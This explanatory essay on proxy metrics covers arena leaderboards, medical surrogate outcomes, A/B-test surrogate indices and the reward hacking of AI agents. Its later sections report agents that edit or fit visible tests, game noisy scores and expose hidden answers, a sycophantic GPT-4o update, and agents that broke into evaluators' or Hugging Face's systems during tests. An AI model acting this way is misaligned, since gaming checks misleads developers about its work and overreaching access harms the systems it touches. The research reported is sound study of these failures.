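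Even if the votes are a fair sample of opinion, developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own models on the real site and found a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical.

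If the versions are identical, the advantage is entirely luck, like that of the highest scorer among twenty equally good coding agents. If they differ, the highest-scoring version may really be the one users like best, and testing several to find it is a sensible use of the votes. The site can distinguish luck from a real difference by discarding the votes from the private test and rating the released model only on new ones, since only a real difference would carry over. This would make the ranking a fairer measure of what visitors like, but it would not make their preferences a better measure of whether an answer is correct.

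### Research with a number to raise

Some research is easy to score, but in other research even experts disagree about what is good. In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents based on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did research with very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults of language models that existing tests can measure, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again.

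The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

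For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way. This supports using several metrics for the same goal, since a trick that raises one may not raise the others.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck.

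Some agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and it repeated a method that already worked.

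In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The score came from an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The agent had optimised for that audit, so the two versions may differ more in behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

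### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the language model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

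The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

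The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts as a substitute for the authors' judgement. One reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The reviewer built into the agents' set-up rejected the papers in all 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, which made the papers more cautious without answering the questions.

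Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to rapid progress if developers used its verdicts as a training reward. But their study can't show whether the reviewer they used is reliable, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result. To find out, someone would have to give it good papers as well.

Human reviewers are not very consistent either. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A developer who trained a system on such decisions would reward luck as well as quality. The original authors could judge the agents' papers better because they had spent months on the same questions. But that kind of review takes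 days, and they knew that AI had written the papers.

The two studies don't show that agents can never do open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions. A second attempt at one of them, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better. The studies also used different standards, since Chen and colleagues didn't ask whether their agents' methods would make a good paper. Still, the same underlying model improved steadily when each attempt produced a meaningful number, and made little progress when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

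### What experiments and proofs can settle

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of this research by how people can evaluate them. People can check some of it by experiment or formal proof, including work that aims to raise a score, such as that of Chen and colleagues. In the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, neither method settles whether the work is right. For example, researchers may have to decide whether a system that behaves well in every test would still do so if it could resist being switched off. They can't safely test this, so they have to judge the arguments.

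Designing a good experiment also takes a lot of hard thinking, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because the result can show that the thinking was wrong.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the research that experiments and proofs can check. He hopes that doing much of this research would help people automate the rest safely, for instance by producing better ways to evaluate arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that many important research tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. People would then be confident in a wrong result, even if no AI system had tried to deceive them.

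The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed in a less dangerous way, because their papers were plainly bad and the experts said so. If agents are trained to satisfy a reviewer who rewards careful wording and a long list of references, they can learn to supply both without finding better answers. Their papers might then be just as wrong but much harder to reject.

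## Does faster feedback make a metric better?

The agents that corrected faults in language models got a score after each half-hour of training, while the agents that wrote research papers got the experts' verdict only at the end. Fast feedback gives people and systems more chances to correct their mistakes, and Wei counts fast checking among the properties that make a task trainable. But the desire for fast feedback can also lead people to measure whatever shows early instead of what matters. For example, a company that wants customers to stay for years may end up steering by clicks because it can count them today.

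### More rounds or a better measure

An invented example shows how these two effects trade off. Suppose a developer improves a product in rounds, producing ten new versions in each. The true values of the new versions are normally distributed around the current version's, with a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the version with the best score. If the metric is exact, the chosen version is on average 1.54 better than the current one. If the metric has a correlation of *ρ* with the true value, the average gain is 1.54*ρ*.

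Suppose the exact metric takes a year to produce a result, which allows one round a year, for a gain of 1.54. A fast proxy with a *ρ* of 0.3 gains 0.46 in its first round but allows many rounds a year.

| Rounds with the fast proxy | Total gain if *ρ* stays at 0.3 | Total gain if *ρ* halves after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 0.92 |

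The fast proxy overtakes the exact metric in the fourth round, provided *ρ* has not fallen by then. If *ρ* halves each round, the fast proxy never catches up. *ρ* could plausibly fall because every round adds optimisation pressure.

Netflix has measured a similar trade-off. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the decisions Netflix would have made using 14 days of data with those it would have made after 63 days, in experiments that gave random groups of members different recommendation algorithms. Of the versions that looked significantly better after 14 days, 79% also did after 63, and none looked significantly worse. Using 14 days of data, Netflix would have identified 65% of the versions that looked significantly better after 63.

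Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more short tests would make up for the missed improvements, while the shorter cycle allows up to four times as many. This assumes that Netflix doesn't run out of equally good ideas and that the benefits of separate changes add up. The comparison also favours the short tests somewhat, because the long-term outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the first 14.

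### Substitute outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers developed much of the theory of fast substitutes. They want to know whether a treatment saves lives, which can take years to find out, so they often measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains it, once we know the surrogate and the patient's characteristics before treatment, knowing whether the patient received the treatment must tell us nothing more about the final outcome. For averages, and leaving out the patient's characteristics, this means

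E[*Y* | *S*, *T*] = E[*Y* | *S*],

where *Y* is the final outcome, *S* the surrogate and *T* the treatment. If two groups of patients have tumours of the same size, and only one group took the drug, both should live equally long on average.

A surrogate can fail this test if the treatment also affects the outcome in some way that bypasses the surrogate. It can also fail if something unobserved influences both the surrogate and the outcome, even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example of this. Let *T* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and let *U* be underlying health, which nobody measures. Suppose that

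*S* = *T* + *U* and *Y* = *S* + *U*.

The treatment raises *S* by 1, which raises *Y* by 1. But among untreated patients *S* equals *U*, so *Y* is twice *S*. A researcher who learned this relationship from untreated patients would expect the treatment to raise *Y* by 2 instead of 1.

In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate but makes the final outcome worse. This happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so researchers tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

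Twenty-seven medical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987, according to the trial record published by the software company Veeva. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had reduced pumping function and at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly, and only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main trial. These patients were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

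In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch reports the final figures, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Even deaths from irregular heart rhythms were more common on the drugs. One year after enrolling, 96% of patients on placebo were free of cardiac arrest or death from an irregular rhythm, compared with 93% of those on the drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias.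 They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

The count of extra beats helped predict which untreated patients would die, but it was useless for steering treatment with these drugs, which evidently also affected the heart in ways the count didn't capture. Failure to suppress the beats can't explain the trial's result, because the trial included only people whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed.

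More rounds of feedback would not have helped a doctor who relied on the count of extra heartbeats. A 24-hour heart recording can show within days whether a drug is reducing them, so the doctor could keep adjusting the dose, and each recording would look better. The feedback would be as fast and as misleading as it was for Hogarth's typhoid doctor.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how easily people can overlook a slow outcome when a fast one looks good. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers still concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, because only 2 of 24 patients on it had severe arrhythmias in the sixth week, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. They noted that they hadn't designed the study to measure survival. Their arrhythmia figures couldn't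 include patients who had died.

### Predicting next year from this week

Online services face the same problem as drug researchers but run far more experiments. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Each typically lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms care most about results over quarters or years.

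The surrogate index is a common way to estimate a change's long-term effect from early data. Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed it in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) to combine several early measures. An analyst first uses past data to learn how these measures predict the long-term outcome. In a new experiment, the analyst then uses the same measures to predict each person's long-term outcome, and compares the average prediction for people who received the change with the average for those who didn't.

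Athey and colleagues tested this on a California programme that helped people find work. Using employment in the first six quarters, they could have estimated the programme's effect over nine years with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) studies the same programme and finds that assuming the average effect in the first 32 quarters would continue gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the true long-term effect. Adding more quarters, earnings and welfare use to a surrogate index brought its estimate closer, but only with statistical methods that limit each measure's influence. The extra measures didn't help with ordinary regression.

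How a company uses early data can matter as much as how early the data arrive. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used experimental data to decide which customers a company should target. Choosing customers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But after the first month, a surrogate index estimated the average effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual 18-month figures did.

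Besides a properly randomised experiment, the index relies on two assumptions. The first is Prentice's criterion. The second, comparability, is that early behaviour predicts the long-term outcome in the new experiment as it did in the past data. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found evidence against both in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. For instance, a permanent change to an app continues to affect people after the early data have come in. The researchers instead predict a new experiment's long-term effect directly from the effects in similar past experiments. On the DoorDash data, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55, this method worked better than the ones they compared it with. The method requires many finished long experiments, which few companies have.

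Serious violations can also go undetected. Chen tested the index on an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using website visits to predict purchases. Its estimates were off by about 25% on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical test for violations detected one in just 11% of random splits of the data. In another experiment, with 14 million users, the test did detect a violation.

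Chen recommends using the final outcomes already available to correct the predictions. Suppose customers join an experiment over four weeks and the company wants to know whether each buys something within two weeks of joining. Halfway through the third week, the company already knows the answer for a fifth of the customers who have joined. It can measure how far off the predictions were for them and adjust the estimate for everyone. The corrected estimate is less precise than the index when the index's assumptions hold, but far more reliable when they don't. The correction still fails if early customers differ from later ones or if purchases are very rare.

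### Choosing between a sensitive measure and a faithful one

When a company has many finished experiments, it can use them to choose a proxy. A useful proxy has to agree with the long-term outcome, but it also has to react to changes strongly enough for an experiment to detect them. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both requirements in one number:

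quality = *r* / √(1 + *noise*/*spread*).

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome. *Noise* is the variance of the random error in an experiment's estimate of the effect on the proxy, and *spread* is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. The next table compares two invented proxies.

| | Faithful but noisy | Sensitive but less faithful |
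|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *Noise*/*spread* in an ordinary experiment | 15 | 1.25 |
| Quality in an ordinary experiment | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Quality with 100 times as many users | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The sensitive proxy is better for the ordinary experiment because random error almost hides the effects on the faithful one. In the larger experiment, the faithful proxy is much better. So no single proxy is best for every experiment, even if the goal stays the same.

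Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. One measure detected an effect in 37% of them but had an agreement score of only 0.22 with the long-term outcome. Another scored 0.61 but detected an effect in only 6%. A weighted combination of measures detected an effect in 18% and scored 0.67.

Random error can make a proxy seem to predict the long-term result better than it does. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will show both more clicks in the first week and more visits two months later, even if the change being tested had no effect. Across many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between the short-term and long-term results. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split each experiment at random into two halves and compare the short-term result from one half with the long-term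 result from the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent, so they no longer create a correlation.

Sometimes a company can observe the goal during the experiment, but the effects on it are too small to detect reliably. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the proxy and the goal, with more weight on the goal in larger experiments. In one Netflix programme, changes affected clicks far more than plays, but the company cared more about plays. The best weight on plays was 48% with 5 million people in each group and about 90% with 25 million.

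Chou's simulations also show why more data cannot make up for an imperfect proxy. As experiments grew, a rule based only on the proxy became more likely to approve changes that had no effect on the goal, because larger experiments can detect smaller effects on the proxy. A better proxy is a reason to run more experiments and make each one smaller.

### When early results point the wrong way

The workshop participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions mostly involve certain kinds of changes, especially changes to the quality of what people see.

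| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some of the rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of the comparison group after three months |

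In each case, a company that trusted the early results would have made the wrong decision by its own long-term measures. Reversals may be rare among ordinary changes and still matter for steering, because a system that searches for whatever raises short-term engagement is likely to find clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Companies also tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so they learn little about which experiments would have recovered.

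A proxy can also stop working because people act on it. One participant described a company that finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, then raises 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every 7 days. But the original prediction was based on people who returned because they liked the service.

Waiting longer doesn't make a metric complete, either. The later results in the table still measure activity and viewing time, so they show what is good for the platform in the long run, which may not be what users want.

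### Thumbs up for flattery

A chatbot's users can rate an answer within seconds, but it may take much longer to find out whether the advice was good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

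The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Although each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

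Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, so part of the check used the same kind of feedback as the training. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it.

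The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fast feedback had contributed to the mistake, but it also helped OpenAI correct it, because people were now looking at how the model behaved as well as whether users approved.

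OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them directly.

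The company wrote these accounts of its own mistake within days and gave no figures. They don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes, which included using fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Long-term satisfaction isn't a complete remedy either, because someone could stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

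### Conditions under which speed helps

A fast signal is most useful when it lies on the causal path to the goal, so that a change affects the goal by affecting the signal. Code that doesn't compile can't fix a bug, so a coding agent can safely use compiler errors to correct its work every few seconds. In the heart trial, by contrast, the drugs caused harm in a way that didn't involve the extra beats.

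An early signal can be a step toward the desired outcome and still be unreliable if a system can raise the signal without improving the outcome. People usually click on a film before they play it, but a misleading picture can attract clicks from people who stop watching after a minute. A developer therefore has to measure later viewing to find out whether the extra clicks lead to as much of it as ordinary clicks do.

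The delayed outcome also has to arrive often enough for the developer to correct the proxy before optimisation makes it useless. In the invented example, suppose *ρ* halves after each round, but after every second round the developer measures the goal and adjusts the proxy, which brings *ρ* back to 0.3. The total gain then reaches 1.85 after five rounds, more than the 1.54 from one exact measurement. Without these corrections, it would never exceed 0.92.

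The developer can keep working while waiting. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) recommends that a company withhold all the changes it has approved using the same proxy from one group of users. Comparing this group with everyone else over a long period shows whether those decisions were good as a whole. Each month, the developer of a coding agent could look at the changes merged six months earlier and count how many the maintainers have since had to repair or undo.

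This is harder when the system changes faster than the outcome appears. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so anything it learned about users after a year would have described a model several versions old. There can be even less time within a single training run, because a model can start to exploit a flawed check partway through, as happened in the experiment with train puzzles.

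## What happens when the system can see or change how it is scored?

A model in training can find a flaw in a check by trying answers and collecting rewards. An agent that can open files and run commands may have a quicker way to a high score, because the tests that grade a coding agent are often in the same project as the code, where the agent can read them and sometimes edit them. Keeping a system apart from its score is a separate task feature from the quality of the check, since even a complete and accurate test suite is not a reliable metric if the agent can rewrite it.

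People tend to lump together three situations that affect a metric differently:

- The agent can see the scoring rule, for instance by reading the tests. The tests measure what they always did, but the agent can now write code that works for those inputs and no others.
- The agent can alter the score or something the score depends on. The number then need not reflect the work at all.
- The task has no honest solution, because the check demands something that the instructions rule out or that nobody can do. Honest work then earns nothing, however well the developer protects the score.

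If a task has no honest solution, any attempt that passes the check has been accepted by mistake. When such a task is accidentally included in training, honest attempts earn no reward, so training can reinforce only attempts that pass the check without solving the task.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible tasks to measure cheating. The researchers took bugs from SWE-bench Verified and short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests expect both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task that could still be passed with the original fix or with no change to the code, which left 349 SWE-bench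 tasks in each version.

The agents had instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass broke the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The kind of problem can't fully account for this gap, because the agents had tools for editing a whole project when working on the bugs and no tools for the LiveCodeBench problems.

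When the researchers hid the tests, the agents hardly ever passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer of the original, solvable bugs. When the agents could read the tests but not edit them, performance on the original bugs recovered. This also greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests, but it didn't stop models that wrote code to fit the tests they could see. Preventing an agent from changing its score therefore removes only part of the problem if the agent can still see how it is scored.

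The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly a result of the design, because an agent can hardly produce a deliberately wrong answer it has never seen. Cheating seldom succeeded, but the agents may still have been trying.

The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues made the instructions stricter. The loosest wording was arguably contradictory, since it told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under a second wording that dropped the demand to pass. Under the strictest wording, which told the agent to stop if the tests were flawed, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

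Another change let the agents end the task at once by requesting human help. On the conflicting bugs, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the solvable bugs from 80% to 83%.

### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

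Most tasks have an honest solution, so it matters whether agents also cheat when they don't need to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs with several steps, such as cleaning data and training a predictive model on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. Thaman planted no exploits but left grading scripts and related files where the agents could access them, as public benchmarks such as SWE-bench often do. A program the agents couldn't access recalculated the right answers, and a set of rules searched the record of each run for shortcuts. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

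The share of exploitative runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and early training but then learned mostly from examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it does show that models with the same opportunity to cheat can do so at very different rates.

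Thaman also wrote harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the same shortcuts available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet is too small to be significant by itself. Thaman concludes that agents exploit a task when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution.

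Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a bug was in its original form, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. This seems to be the opposite of Thaman's result, but both can be right. The impossible tasks have no honest solution that could become harder, and an agent still has to understand the project before it can write a change that passes. Greater difficulty therefore makes cheating harder in their experiment, whereas in Thaman's it makes the honest solution harder without making cheating harder.

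Some evidence suggests that hiding the score may lead agents to exploit the task more. When Thaman linked the steps into chains, the exploit rate jumped once the chain reached a fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't check their own work. This is a reasonable guess, but the fifth step also comes late in a long job and differs from the earlier steps in other ways, and each model attempted only five chains of each length.

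Separating the agents from the grading still reduced exploits far more than it reduced success. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Used alone, stricter and better-protected grading reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. Whether agents can see the grading and whether they can change it therefore both seem to matter, although the stricter grading also included tighter rules about the format of answers.

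### Rates from tasks that nobody rigged

Some of these tests were arguably bound to find cheating. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench only by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and both of its AI judges found reward hacking in 681 of 1,258 runs. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent would cheat in ordinary work.

| Kind of task | Source of the opportunity | How often agents cheated |
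|---|---|---|
| Bugs with altered tests | Researchers removed every honest solution | 54% or 76% of tasks for GPT-5 |
| Machine-learning tasks with bait | Researchers planted shortcuts | 54% of runs |
| Data and software jobs | Researchers copied common grading practice | 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model |
| Hardest tasks in a capability evaluation | Nobody planted any | 16% of successful runs |

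Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports the last figure, which comes from METR's own evaluations. It covers only runs that seemed to succeed, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Successful cheating would be a smaller share of all runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, advises against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It also recommends that every report state whether the agent had a chance to inspect the tests or scoring code.

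METR's *Progress Report* (2026) rests mainly on what agents did in real use and in capability evaluations, and gives little weight to staged demonstrations or to benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave. It still found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

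The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same in its regular cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find hidden text by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody prompted them to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

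Cheating also happens outside rigged tests, though the sceptic is right about the rates. Rigged tests are still the better source on what a task feature does, because the researchers could hide the tests from the system or change the instructions while keeping the rest of the task the same. They can't use records from ordinary work to separate the effect of a visible score from that of a hard task or a careless instruction.

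Impossible tasks also occur outside experiments. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had already found tests that require details the problem description never mentions. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking, identified nine ambiguous problems in its own dataset, including some where the tests accept only one of several valid answers. Models cheated much more often on these nine problems. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up error made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that accidentally included impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents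 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

A broken task can therefore do more damage than its share of a benchmark suggests. If agents always failed it, the developer would lose only a little information. But a capable agent may keep looking for a way to pass, and any way it finds will be one the developer didn't want.

### Three time horizons for one model

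Cheating also makes it hard to say what a system can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and summarises a model's ability as its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. When METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In some of the attempts, the model exposed hidden tests or the expected answer.

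METR then had to decide how to count the runs in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. This choice can change a time horizon much more, because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve crosses 50%. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest shift in the curve changes that length a lot. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest time horizon estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

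Each treatment also depends on an assumption that nobody could check from these runs. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives full credit for tasks the model may have been unable to solve. Leaving the runs out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. It also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

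METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the lowest, which has the narrowest interval, depends on METR having caught the cheating. The interval doesn't account for cheating METR may have missed, or for the possibility that another rule would have been fairer. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon under different instructions.

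The highest estimate, a horizon of 270 hours, is also far beyond anything the model attempted, since the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called this set of tasks nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. Longer tasks would solve that problem if agents did not cheat, but METR has found agents cheating to finish long tasks too, so adding them might not solve it.

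Even the model's rank depends on how cheating is scored. With cheating counted as failure, Transformer places GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, the model would score far higher than under the standard rule, and a reader might take that for a leap in ability. METR judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

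## How can one find out that a metric is failing, and what can be done?

METR had to look for cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol before it could debate how to count it. The pass rate alone would have suggested that the model was very capable. Developers who train on a verifier's verdicts face the same problem, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

### What the verdicts cannot show

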